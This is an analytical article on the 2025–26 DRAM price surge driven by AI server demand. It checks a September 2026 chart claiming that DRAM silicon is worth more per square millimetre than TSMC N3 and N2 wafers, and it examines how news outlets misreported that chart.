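In April there were signs that the boom might be fading. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Apr. 2026* (2026) reported that contract prices for PC memory were still rising, but more slowly, because expensive components were hurting PC sales. Spot prices had stopped climbing. Wccftech's *Samsung Is Unfazed by the DRAM Crash Hysteria* reported that a modest fall in spot prices had set off talk of a crash and a drop in memory makers' shares. It also reported that Samsung was raising its prices by only about 30 per cent for the second quarter, after doubling them in the first.

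TrendForce forecast a much larger price rise, of 58 to 63 per cent for conventional DRAM in the second quarter, and the results fit that forecast better. Total DRAM revenue grew by 59.5 per cent that quarter with only a modest increase in bits shipped, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Unless the increase in bits was much larger than "modest" suggests, average prices must have risen by well over 30 per cent.

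*3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (TechNews, 2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that contract prices would rise by 13 to 18 per cent in the third quarter. TrendForce still described supply as extremely short, but expected weaker consumer demand and already high prices to slow the increase. Four days later, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that suppliers were signalling increases of about 30 per cent, and more for server modules. The actual increase seems to have been between these figures. *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026) put third-quarter revenue growth at 24.5 per cent, and Counterpoint estimates that shipments grew by about 4 per cent. Together these imply an average price increase of about 20 per cent (1.245 / 1.04), though that average includes HBM.

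TrendForce (2026) listed an 8-gigabyte DDR5 laptop module at an average contract price of $133 on 30 September, unchanged from its previous update, so the price probably applied in August too. That is $2.08 per gigabit, or $33 for each of the module's four 16 Gb chips, and a dollar or two less per chip after deducting the circuit board. Applying TrendForce's forecasts to the first-quarter price gives a higher figure of $36 to $40 per chip. This may be because the forecasts cover all conventional DRAM, including server memory, which rose faster in price than PC memory in late 2025.

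Fortune's contract price for September is much higher, at $48 per chip. Four such chips would cost $192, more than the finished module. TrendForce's DDR4 prices for 30 September show the same oddity, with four 16 Gb chips at $208 and an 8-gigabyte module at $148. In early 2025 a module had cost more than its chips. The reversal is most likely because PC makers, who buy modules in bulk, were paying far less per gigabit than smaller customers who bought loose chips. The module price gives a more conservative comparison with TSMC, and it is still twice the N2 threshold.

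Spot prices had meanwhile risen much further than contract prices before levelling off. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) reported that DDR5 spot prices rose 600 per cent in the six months to February, which implies a chip price above $40. Spot prices were still climbing in July, when contract increases had begun to slow, according to *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (Han, 2026). By 5 August, the spot market was moving sideways, with few deals because buyers and sellers could not agree on a price, according to *Memory Spot Price Update* (TrendForce, 2026).

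### More money for about the same amount of memory

DRAM makers' revenue rose by about as much as the price series, which supports the series. Global DRAM revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). It then grew by 29, 81, 59.5 and 24.5 per cent in successive quarters, to more than $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 4.65 times the figure a year earlier. Counterpoint, which compiles its own data, found a similar increase of 369 per cent, to just under $200 billion.

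钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* reports that Counterpoint's 369 per cent growth in revenue is measured against the previous year, while its estimated growth in shipments of about 4 per cent is measured against the previous quarter. News reports often paired the two figures, but because they cover different periods, dividing 4.69 by 1.04 does not show that prices rose to 4.5 times their level a year earlier.

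Prices rose over the year by a factor of 4.69 divided by one plus the yearly growth in bits shipped, which Counterpoint's figures do not include. The factor is 4.7 if makers shipped no more bits than a year before, 4.3 if they shipped 10 per cent more, and 3.9 if they shipped 20 per cent more. TrendForce expected little growth in shipments around the turn of the year and saw only modest growth in the spring, so a little over four seems the best estimate. The figure of 4.5 is possible but a bit high.

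Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) gives an average price of $1.90 per gigabit for the third quarter, along with Counterpoint's breakdown of revenue by product. Ordinary memory accounted for most of the growth in revenue. Revenue from DDR rose by 500 per cent in a year and revenue from LPDDR by nearly 400 per cent, while revenue from HBM almost doubled. Total DRAM revenue was 4.69 times its level a year earlier, so HBM's share must have fallen by more than half.

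### Cloud budgets

AI raised demand for ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Answering a single question uses mostly accelerators, but an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, also runs programs, searches files and calls other software on ordinary processors with ordinary DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes servers moving from about one processor for every four accelerators towards equal numbers. Counterpoint puts the current ratio at one to two, and finds that each processor socket in Nvidia's latest racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. A system that moves from one processor per four accelerators to one per two, and also has nearly three times as much DRAM per processor, has almost six times as much ordinary DRAM per accelerator.

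Prices began to rise in autumn 2025, when the large cloud companies and AI developers were settling their data-centre budgets for 2026 and beyond. In September Micron raised its prices by 30 per cent, according to Burch, and Samsung told large customers to expect increases of up to 30 per cent in the fourth quarter. At the end of October TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in contract prices from 8–13 per cent to 18–23 per cent. A later TrendForce estimate, listed by GII Research, put the rise in server DRAM prices at 43 to 48 per cent. By then cloud companies were negotiating supplies for 2027.

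Phone and PC makers cut back as prices rose, and TechRadar reports that their shipments fell by about 20 per cent. Cloud companies kept ordering because a data centre full of expensive accelerators earns nothing until its servers have memory. Other customers had to match what the cloud companies paid or lose their allocation. TrendForce reported this in November 2025 and again in June 2026.

Counterpoint expected servers to account for 56 per cent of the world's spending on memory and flash storage in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2025 (The Korea Times, 2026). It also expected the market to be 4.2 times as large, so spending for servers would rise more than sixfold. Other buyers would spend almost three times as much as before, and in many cases get less for it.

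By August 2026 memory had become one of the largest items in the large cloud providers' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage together would take 47 per cent of the providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. It forecast that the providers' total capital spending would rise 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027.

These forecasts imply that cloud companies will more than double their spending on memory in 2027 while cutting everything else by nearly a tenth. If their total spending in 2025 is set at 100, they would spend 198 in 2026, with 93 going on memory and 105 on everything else, including buildings, power, networks and processors. In 2027 they would spend 297, with 202 going on memory and 95 on the rest. Such a cut is hard to square with a continuing construction boom, so the 68 per cent share forecast for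 memory in 2027 may well prove too high.

The 2026 figure is easier to believe, but some of the growth in cloud budgets comes from the higher price of memory, as TrendForce acknowledges. The budgets drove up memory prices in late 2025, and from then on the higher prices increased the budgets. If the companies paid four times as much per gigabit in 2026 as in 2025, the memory that cost them 93 would have cost about 23 at the old prices, and their total spending would have risen by 28 per cent instead of 98.

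### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

The rush grew in October 2025 with the news that OpenAI planned to take up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, its data-centre programme. Reports described this as 40 per cent of the world's output.

Burch quotes Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, as saying that OpenAI was seeking to order the 900,000 wafers "in 2029", with no indication of how many it would take before then. In February 2026 Samsung could process about 680,000 wafers a month and SK hynix about 620,000. If OpenAI had taken 900,000 of that 1.3 million, the two companies would have had less than a third of their output left for all their other customers, including Nvidia. The 40 per cent refers to the capacity the industry expects to have in future.

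OpenAI therefore cannot have caused the shortage of winter 2025–26 by using up the chips. But the news could have alarmed other buyers, who now had reason to fear years of short supply. Burch reports that memory prices rose further after the announcement.

Burch also suggests that OpenAI may be buying more memory than it needs so that consumers cannot afford devices that can run AI models locally. Burch compares 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, with the about 3 million that a 10-gigawatt Stargate cluster would need. (Burch's own inputs, 3 million circuit boards with half a wafer of memory each, give 1.5 million.) This comparison sets one cluster against a full year of deliveries at a rate that the makers could hardly reach before 2029. By then OpenAI may have other clusters to fill and older ones to replace. Burch offers no direct evidence of the motive, and the growth in server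 demand is enough to explain the prices.

### Why supply did not respond

For the first few months, DRAM makers covered the shortage from inventory. According to Burch, inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of demand in July 2025 to three weeks by early December. Once the makers had sold their reserves, they had to fill every additional order from current production, and prices doubled in the next quarter.

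Existing factories had a little spare capacity. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that Samsung had raised the number of wafers it started each month from 450,000 to 600,000. A maker can use up this spare capacity only once. After that, it can install more equipment in the space it has, convert lines to a newer process, or take capacity from another product. In November 2025, Samsung announced that it would switch some flash storage production to DRAM.

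Smaller producers could not make up the shortfall either. They have traditionally expanded by buying used machines from the big makers, but Burch reports that the Korean companies were keeping theirs in storage because they feared US punishment if the machines ended up with firms close to China. Counterpoint does not expect most of the new factories to start production until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

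In the second quarter of 2026, DRAM makers also reserved most of their additional output for high-capacity server modules, which left little for PCs and phones. Micron had already decided in December 2025 to close Crucial, its consumer brand, so it could serve larger customers in faster-growing markets.

### DDR5 overtakes HBM3E

HBM3E must sell for more than three times as much per gigabit as DDR5 to earn more per wafer, and in mid-2025 it still did. It lost that advantage within months, as the boom in ordinary DRAM sharply raised DDR5 prices but not HBM3E prices.

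If HBM3E sold for four times DDR5's highest March 2025 price of $0.36 per gigabit, it would cost $1.44. A wafer of DDR5 would then earn as much as a wafer of HBM3E once DDR5 reached a third of the HBM3E price, or $0.48. DDR5's contract price was already $0.54 in October. If HBM3E sold for five times the March DDR5 price, or $1.80, the two wafers would earn the same with DDR5 at $0.60, which it passed later in the quarter. DDR5 also needs no stacking, so it becomes more profitable than HBM3E even before its revenue per wafer catches up.

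TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would overtake HBM3E in early 2026, assuming that contract prices would rise by about 20 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Server contract prices rose by more than twice that much, so DDR5 may have overtaken HBM3E before the end of 2025.

HBM3E prices lagged. TrendForce expected them to be lower in 2026 than in 2025 because all three large makers were now competing to sell it and buyers had comfortable stocks. In the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint found that HBM3E was getting cheaper while ordinary DRAM prices surged, GamesBeat reported. TechInsights said HBM sold for close to the same price per bit as conventional DRAM, even though it cost roughly three times as much to make.

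At the same price per gigabit, a wafer of HBM, the memory built for AI accelerators, brings in only a third as much money as a wafer of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers. In mid-2026, with DDR5 at about $2 per gigabit, 1b silicon was worth $0.87 per square millimetre as DDR5 and about $0.29 as HBM. DDR5 was therefore worth more than N2 silicon, at $0.424, while HBM was well below N2 and almost exactly level with N3.

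Makers responded by moving some capacity back to DDR5, according to TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Each wafer moved replaces one unit of HBM with three units of DDR5, so even a small shift helps buyers of ordinary memory. The shift also made HBM scarcer, which gave makers an argument for raising its price. They had begun to price both products by what a wafer could earn, and HBM customers increasingly had to outbid DDR5 customers.

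## September 2026: the chart, its arithmetic and how it was reported

Kurnal Insights also photographs the insides of chips. Ten days after posting the DRAM chart, it published the first pictures of the silicon in Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), which describes Kurnal as a semiconductor analysis organisation. The pictures showed two stacked dies of 11.13 by 10.84 mm, one for computing and one for fast on-chip memory. Such pictures show how large a die is, which is half of what one needs to value DRAM by area, but not what anyone pays for a wafer or a gigabit.

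The post of 20 September had a single line of text, "DRAM Wafer price is more expensive than TSMC N3 Wafer Price", above an image of the chart. N2 appeared only in the chart. Several later news reports led with the N2 comparison, which is more striking but less certain.

### The figures in the chart

Kurnal Insights assumed a wafer price for each TSMC process and a single price of $1.50 per gigabit for three generations of DRAM. The table gives the results, along with the value of a whole wafer and the ratios to N3 and N2.

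| Silicon | Assumption | Value per mm² | Value per wafer | Relative to N3 | Relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | $20,000 per wafer | $0.283 | $20,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| TSMC N2 | $30,000 per wafer | $0.424 | $30,000 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1y DRAM | 0.219 Gb/mm² | $0.329 | $23,200 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| 1z DRAM | 0.273 Gb/mm² | $0.410 | $28,900 | 1.45 | 0.96 |
| 1b DRAM | 0.436 Gb/mm² | $0.654 | $46,200 | 2.31 | 1.54 |

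DRAM makers sell chips rather than wafers, so the "DRAM wafer price" in the post is the sales value of the memory on a wafer. For 1b, that is about $46,200 if working memory chips cover the entire surface.

All three DRAM generations are worth more per square millimetre than N3, as the post claimed, but only 1b is worth more than N2. The price per gigabit is the same in every DRAM row, so their differences in value come entirely from density. 1b holds almost exactly twice as many bits per square millimetre as 1y.

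At $1.50 per gigabit, DRAM matches N3's price per square millimetre if it stores 0.189 Gb/mm², and N2's if it stores 0.283 Gb/mm². Samsung reached 0.189 with 1x, its first 10 nm-class generation, so the claim about N3 does not depend on the newest memory. Matching N2 requires a density between those of 1z and 1a, and the chart omits 1a. TechInsights measured 0.315 Gb/mm² in a Micron 1a die. At the chart's price, that silicon would be worth $0.47 per square millimetre, 11 per cent more than N2.

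The chart simplifies by using one price for all three generations, which go into different products. 超能网's *AI需求推动DRAM价值飙升* (2026) explains that Samsung and SK hynix use 1b as a main process for DDR5, while 1z mostly goes into DDR4 and phone memory. By the end of September, DDR4 had become more expensive than DDR5, with the contract price of an 8-gigabyte module about 11 per cent higher. The chart therefore probably undervalues 1z silicon sold as DDR4.

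The same article lists HBM3E among the products made with 1b, but the chart's density does not apply to HBM, whose dies are about twice as large for the same capacity.

### The dies behind the densities

Two of the three densities match published teardowns to the third decimal place. The 1b figure matches a 36.68 mm² Samsung die that, according to the Finnish electronics site ETN, TechInsights found in a Vivo X200 Pro Satellite phone. The 1z figure matches a 12 Gb Samsung die of 43.98 mm² described in Signal Integrity Journal. Kurnal Insights very likely based its calculation on these dies, whether it took the numbers from the teardowns or measured the chips itself.

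The origin of the 1y figure is less clear. The 1y predecessor of that 12 Gb die had the same capacity and measured 53.53 mm², which gives 0.224 Gb/mm². A Samsung DDR5 die that TechInsights measured comes to 0.217, and the chart's 0.219 lies between the two. Using either die's density instead would change the value of 1y silicon by less than a cent per square millimetre.

Both matching dies are LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, while the $1.50 price is close to that of DDR5. This mismatch hardly matters for 1b. SK hynix's 1b DDR5 die, which Choe lists at 37.98 mm², is slightly less dense than Samsung's phone die, but at the chart's price it would still be worth $0.632 per square millimetre, 1.49 times the figure for N2.

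Whether 1z comes out above N2 depends on which die is used. TechInsights found 0.247 Gb/mm² in a Micron DDR4 die of that generation, 0.296 in one from SK hynix and 0.299 in one from Samsung. At $1.50 per gigabit, the Micron silicon is worth $0.37 per square millimetre, well below N2, but the other two are worth $0.44 and $0.45, slightly above it. If Kurnal Insights had picked a different Samsung die, its chart would have shown two generations above N2 instead of one.

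### The leaks behind the wafer prices

TSMC generally reveals its wafer prices only to customers, so both foundry figures come from leaks to the press. The $20,000 figure for N3 dates from the process's launch in 2022. When Tom's Hardware reported it, the site warned that large buyers such as Apple and Nvidia might pay less than base prices. Notebookcheck's *TSMC 3nm wafer costs surge to $18,000* gives a lower estimate of $18,000 a wafer from Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies. At that price, N3 would cost $0.255 per square millimetre, and 1b DRAM would be worth 2.6 times as much instead of 2.3.

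The $30,000 price for an N2 wafer was circulating before TSMC had started mass production. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) took it from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which cited supply-chain sources. In *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, Tom's Hardware considered a steep price reasonable because N2 would probably need more steps on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost around $200 million each, but it noted that the $30,000 figure might not be accurate. The figure has since appeared in many places, but this adds little evidence if all the reports rely on the same leak.

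The leaked prices may have been too low by September 2026. *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that demand for AI chips was giving both foundries more leverage over prices. A higher N2 price would narrow DRAM's lead, but eliminating it would take a 54 per cent rise, to about $46,200 a wafer. Commercial Times suggested a price of up to $45,000 even for the processes that will follow N2.

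Rapidus's target price is also a hint that $30,000 is too high. The Japanese company, which plans to start mass production of 2 nm chips in 2027, wants to "at least match, or slightly undercut" TSMC, its chief executive told Nikkei. Its target is ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million per wafer, which TrendForce converts to between $18,460 and $21,540. That is 28 to 38 per cent below $30,000, which is more than a slight undercut. If TSMC charged $21,540, N2 would cost $0.305 per square millimetre, and even 1y DRAM would be worth more than that.

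The Rapidus target is weak evidence about TSMC's prices, because Rapidus is a newcomer with a strong incentive to advertise a low price and the dollar amount depends on the exchange rate. It does show how little outsiders know about N2 pricing. Wafer prices are not known precisely enough to justify two decimal places in the chart's ratio of 1.54, but the errors would have to be large to reverse the result for 1b.

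### The price of $1.50 and the eTT check

Silva describes the price of $1.50 per gigabit, or $24 for a 16 Gb chip, as a spot-price assumption, and Tom's Hardware compared it with the market. On 21 September, the day after the post, the average spot price of eTT-grade 16 Gb DDR5 chips on DRAMeXchange was $24.80, or $1.55 per gigabit. At the chart's density for 1b, this gives $0.676 per square millimetre, about 3 per cent more than the $0.654 at $1.50 per gigabit.

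At $1.55 per gigabit, the value of 1z DRAM rises from $0.410 to $0.423 per square millimetre, which is within half a per cent of N2's.

The check combines the price of a DDR5 chip with the density of a phone die. Dividing $24.80 by the 37.98 mm² area of SK hynix's 1b DDR5 die avoids this mismatch and gives $0.653 per mm², almost exactly the figure in the chart. The slightly low price and the slightly high density happen to cancel.

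Silicon from older production lines brings in much less per square millimetre. At $24.80 a chip, SK hynix's first 16 Gb DDR5 die, a 75.21 mm² part made on the 1y process, would bring in $0.33 per square millimetre, less than N2. A DRAM maker's average revenue per square millimetre therefore depends on how much of its output has moved to newer processes, and will be lower than the 1b figure while older lines are running.

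Few chips were sold at the eTT price. Tom's Hardware cites TrendForce's market update of 9 September, which described DDR5 spot buying as limited and deals as sporadic. The check therefore shows only that $1.50 was close to a real quoted price.

The result also depends on the grade of the chip, because eTT chips normally sell for less than branded ones. Each extra dollar on the price of a 16 Gb chip adds 2.7 cents to the value of a square millimetre of 1b. If branded DDR5 had cost about 5 per cent more than eTT, as branded DDR-400 did two decades ago, it would have sold for about $26 and made 1b worth $0.71 per square millimetre.

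The gap was probably much wider in 2026. Burch's figures imply that a 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost more than $40 on the spot market in February, and spot prices had dipped only modestly since. At $40 a chip, 1b would be worth $1.09 per square millimetre, more than two and a half times as much as N2. Kurnal Insights used a price close to eTT, which is low for the spot market, so its estimate is lower than a reader might expect from the word "spot".

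### How a selling price became a cost

Within five days of the post, reports appeared in English, Chinese, German and Russian. They mostly repeated the numbers correctly but often misstated what the $0.654 measured, and some readers will have concluded that DRAM had become more expensive to manufacture than processors.

The confusion began with the first English report, Shilov's article of 22 September. Its headline described memory chips as "more expensive than compute chips on a per-area basis", and its subtitle was "But there is a catch." Shilov opened by writing that "the cost of manufacturing memory chips" could be higher than the price of the same area of N2 and N3 silicon, but Kurnal Insights had not estimated manufacturing costs.

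The body of the article corrects this by distinguishing the selling value of DRAM from TSMC's processing charge, and adds that DDR5 is considerably cheaper to produce than logic chips on N3. Tom's Hardware updated the article the next day but left the opening unchanged, so anyone who read only the first paragraph would have been misled.

The first Chinese report, in 超能网 on 23 September, avoided the mistake even though it relied on Tom's Hardware. It described the DRAM figures as values and noted that the TSMC figures did not fully account for yield and were not the selling prices of finished chips.

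Silva's report, published on the British site KitGuru that week, also distinguished DRAM revenue from the foundry figures, which it called "wafer processing costs". That term is accurate for TSMC's customers, who pay the wafer price, but for TSMC the price is revenue and includes a profit. Silva's introduction was too broad in placing "modern DRAM generations" above leading-edge logic, since only 1b is worth more than both TSMC processes in the chart.

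Schräer's article in the German publication Hartware on 25 September gave the clearest account. It described the DRAM figure as a theoretical sales value from the start. However, it also stated that HBM sold for much more per bit than DDR5, which was no longer true by mid-2026.

The Russian site iXBT made a different error on the same day, when MPAK (2026), in *Память DRAM настолько породажала*, wrote that memory now cost more per square millimetre than TSMC's most modern chips. But $0.424 covers only processing the silicon. Commercial Times put the cost of developing a single 2 nm chip at $725 million. Spread over ten million chips of 100 mm² each, development alone would add $0.725 per square millimetre, more than the chart's value for 1b DRAM.

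MPAK noticed that 1z DRAM was worth roughly as much per square millimetre as N2, and called this impossible in a normal market. DRAM had been worth about as much as leading-edge logic in 2018, also during a boom. The difference in 2026 was that an old DRAM generation could match TSMC's latest process.

The report furthest from the original was *1b DRAM晶圆单位成本较台积电N2高54%* (2026), from the Chinese news site DoNews. Its headline and text presented the selling price of 1b DRAM, $0.654 per square millimetre, as a cost 54 per cent higher than N2's. It said AI demand and slow expansion had driven this cost up, but a shortage raises a chip's price, and most of the increase is profit for the maker. DoNews also called 1b a sub-10 nm process, though Choe's measurements put it above 12 nm. A disclaimer under the item says that an AI model generated it automatically.

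DoNews and iXBT both attributed the chart to "Kernel Insight", which DoNews described as Korean. iXBT also credited ZDNet. The misspelling of "Kurnal" as "Kernel" may have come from a Korean report, because the two could be spelled the same way in Korean script.

### The caveats in Tom's Hardware

Besides the difference between selling value and processing price, Tom's Hardware raised several objections to the comparison, some of which affect the two sides differently than the article implies.

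It noted that the TSMC figures ignore unusable wafer edges, the strips lost when the wafer is cut, test structures and defective dies, and so understate what TSMC's customers pay for usable silicon. These losses do not reduce TSMC's revenue per square millimetre, because it receives the full wafer price however many dies work. A DRAM maker is paid only for working chips, so a comparison of what the two kinds of factory earn should deduct the losses from the DRAM figures, which the chart does not do.

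Correcting for packaging would also reduce DRAM's lead. The article pointed out that logic chips need more expensive packaging than memory, and that the calculation leaves this out. But only the DRAM price includes packaging, so subtracting it would lower the DRAM figure and leave the TSMC figure unchanged.

The article's remaining objections concern the prices. TSMC's wafer prices depend on the customer, the volume and other terms, so no single price applies to everyone. For DRAM, Tom's Hardware considered contract prices a much better basis for comparison than spot prices, but wrote that it did not know them and that they might be lower.

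The article therefore left open whether a wafer brings in more revenue for a DRAM maker than for TSMC. This was far more cautious than the headline, and reasonable for an article based only on a spot quotation. Third-quarter contract estimates of $32 to $33 for a 16 Gb DDR5 chip were higher than the eTT price, though the largest customers may have negotiated better terms.

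## Does the result hold with contract prices, usable silicon and company accounts?

Even when only sellable chips are counted, at contract prices, a wafer of 1b DRAM brings in more than TSMC is thought to charge for an N2 wafer. The lead is much smaller across all the DRAM that Samsung and SK hynix produce, including HBM and chips from older processes. It is about 10 per cent, so a price rise of that size at TSMC would cancel it.

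| Measure | DRAM revenue per wafer | Relative to N2 at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1b in the chart, at $24 per chip | $46,200 | 1.54 |
| 1b after losses, at $24 per chip | $38,900 | 1.30 |
| 1b after losses, at a contract price of $32 | $51,800 | 1.73 |
| Samsung, all DRAM, third quarter 2026 | $35,700 | 1.19 |
| SK hynix, all DRAM, third quarter 2026 | $29,800 | 0.99 |
| Both companies together | $32,900 | 1.10 |

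"After losses" means that the wafer holds 1,800 dies and the maker sells 90 per cent of them. The company figures are revenue divided by estimated wafer capacity.

### Contract prices

Large buyers paid about $32 for a 16 Gb DDR5 chip in the third quarter of 2026, or $2.00 per gigabit, compared with the $1.50 Kurnal Insights had assumed. At that contract price, a square millimetre of 1b silicon is worth $0.87, a little over twice the N2 figure.

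| Price used | Per Gb | Value of 1b per mm² | Relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | $1.50 | $0.65 | 1.5 |
| eTT spot price, 21 September | $1.55 | $0.68 | 1.6 |
| Average for DRAM, third quarter | $1.90 | $0.83 | 2.0 |
| DDR5 contract price, from modules | $2.00 | $0.87 | 2.1 |
| DDR5 contract price, loose chips | $3.00 | $1.31 | 3.1 |

In a shortage, contract prices are normally below spot prices, but the spot price that Tom's Hardware used was for the cheaper eTT grade.

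Customs data support the rise in contract prices, because they reflect what exporters charged. 红茶 (2026), in *DRAM价格直逼黄金！1公斤可换620克黄金、9公斤就能买上海一套房*, reported that DRAM chips left South Korea at an average of $92,183 per kilogram in the first 20 days of August, five times the price a year earlier. The contract price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip rose by a factor of 4 to 4.6, from $7–8 in September 2025 to $32. The price per kilogram should rise somewhat faster than the price per gigabit, because newer chips store more bits per gram.

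Shop prices are less consistent. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit sold for around $392 in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. That is $1.53 per gigabit, less than PC makers were paying under contract. Its sixteen 16 Gb chips would have cost $397 at the eTT price of 21 September, so the cheapest kits were probably made from eTT chips or older stock. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found 64-gigabyte kits at $1,300 to $1,400, or about $2.60 per gigabit.

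One published price that appears to confirm the chart almost certainly refers to a different chip. Edaily's *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배* (2026) put the August price of DRAM at $25, 4.4 times the price a year earlier. That implies a price of about $5.70 in August 2025, when an 8 Gb DDR4 chip cost about that much and a 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost more. The $25 was therefore most likely the price of an 8 Gb chip, which is more than $3 per gigabit. The average price rose again in September, but more slowly, according to Edaily's *D램·낸드 가격 9월에도 사상 최고…상승 속도는 주춤* (2026).

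DDR4 prices at this level raise 1z above N2, whereas the chart placed it just below. PC makers paid less per gigabit for whole DDR4 modules, $2.31, but even at that price 1z silicon was worth $0.57 to $0.69 per square millimetre. The oldest generation in the chart, 1y, comes to $0.44 at the DDR5 contract price. At these prices, all three generations are worth more than N2, though 1y only just.

Mujtaba reported a second-quarter average price of $28.50 for 16 Gb, citing Sigmaintell. The survey left out DDR5, so the price applies to DDR4, which is made on an older process. At the density of 1z, it works out to $0.44 to $0.53 per square millimetre, still above N2. The same price at the density of 1b would give $0.78, but Mujtaba added that DDR5 buyers were faring much worse, which suggests that this figure is too low for 1b.

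### Price limits in long-term agreements

Published contract prices may overstate what the largest customers pay. Burke and colleagues describe DRAM makers committing to larger and longer long-term agreements (LTAs) with fewer customers, and TechInsights also found that LTAs were becoming more common among large buyers. Many LTAs set a maximum price. According to Evertiq, TrendForce estimated that these caps covered nearly half the volume customers were buying.

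An LTA price ceiling lowers a maker's revenue only when the market price is above it. Suppose half of all DDR5 sells at the contract price of $2.00 per gigabit and the other half at a lower ceiling. The ceiling would have to be $1.00 to bring the average down to the chart's $1.50. Even if the makers gave that half away, they would average $1.00, slightly more than the N2 break-even price of $0.97. So with half of sales capped, ceilings alone cannot bring 1b below N2, at least before counting losses on the wafer.

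They also seem to have had little effect by the third quarter. Le Monde Informatique published an average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit, only 5 per cent below the DDR5 contract price. The buyers with the most bargaining power, the North American cloud companies, did not buy everything at the agreed prices. They ordered more server modules after signing their LTAs, and TrendForce named those orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the quarter.

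### Wafer edges and failed dies

The chart does not account for losses at the wafer's edge or from failed dies. These losses are moderate for a small die such as Samsung's 16 Gb 1b chip.

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies of area *S* that fit on a 300 mm wafer:

Dies per wafer ≈ 70,686 ÷ *S* − 942 ÷ √(2 × *S*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second estimates how many dies the round edge cuts off. For a 36.68 mm² die, the result is 1,927 − 110, or about 1,817. Leaving a 0.1 mm gap between dies for the saw reduces the number to about 1,760. If the outermost 3 mm of the wafer is also unusable, about 1,690 remain.

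With 1,800 dies, a yield of 90 per cent and a price of $24 per die, the wafer brings in about $38,900 (1,800 × 0.9 × $24), or 1.3 times the N2 price. With the stricter count of 1,690 dies, it brings in $36,500, or 1.2 times the N2 price. At the $32 contract price, the wafer brings in $51,800 with 1,800 dies and $48,700 with 1,690.

DRAM makers keep their yields secret, so the 90 per cent yield is an assumption. To earn less than $30,000 from the wafer at $24 per chip, a maker would have to sell fewer than 1,250 of the 1,800 dies, a yield of about 69 per cent. At $32, it would have to sell fewer than 938, a yield of about 52 per cent. Yields that low would be surprising on an established process. Makers also build spare rows and columns of cells into each die to replace faulty ones, and they can sell many chips that miss the top grade at a discount.

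A new process such as Samsung's 1c is more likely to have such yields. If Samsung's 1a is about as dense as Micron's, the 70 per cent gain in bits per wafer means 1c stores roughly 0.54 Gb/mm². At that density and the chart's price, Samsung would match N2 even if it could sell only just over half of a 1c wafer's area. At the contract price, it would need to sell about 40 per cent.

The DRAM price also has to cover packaging and testing. At $24 per chip, the DRAM maker's lead over N2 after the losses is about $8,900 per wafer, or $5.50 for each chip sold, so packaging and testing would have to cost $5.50 per chip to remove it. Complete 8 Gb DDR4 chips sold for $1.30 in September 2023, and 16 Gb DDR5 chips sold for roughly $4.30 to $5.80 in March 2025. Those prices had to cover the silicon as well as packaging and testing, so packaging and testing cannot plausibly cost $5.50.

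### What the losses cost TSMC's customers

At $24 per chip, each percentage point of yield is worth about $430 per wafer to a DRAM maker. For logic, TSMC's customer bears the loss from defective chips. The customer's cost per *usable* square millimetre is therefore higher than $0.424 and rises steeply with chip size.

Suppose that any 100 mm² of an N2 wafer has a 90 per cent chance of being free of defects. About 640 dies of that size fit on the wafer, and 576 of them work. At $30,000 for the wafer, the customer pays $52 for each working die, or $0.52 per usable square millimetre. A die of 800 mm², about the largest that chipmakers can print in one piece, covers eight times the area, so its chance of being free of defects is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Only about 64 of these dies fit on the wafer and 27 or 28 work, so the customer pays nearly $1,100 for each working die, or about $1.36 per usable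 square millimetre.

A company designing a very large N2 processor could therefore pay more for each working square millimetre of bare logic than a PC maker pays for finished DDR5, the reverse of the ranking in the chart. The figure for such processors is lower than $1.36 if the designer can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest, as is common with AI accelerators.

### TSMC's wafer prices

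The best available estimate for an N2 wafer in 2026 is still around $30,000, and it is not much firmer than when it first leaked. Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* repeats that price and puts it 50 per cent above N3, and N3 80 per cent above the 2018 price of a 7 nm wafer. If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000, N3 would cost $18,000 and N2 $27,000. The other price that circulates for N3, $20,000, would give $30,000 for N2, so the disagreement over N3 may account for $3,000 of the uncertainty about N2.

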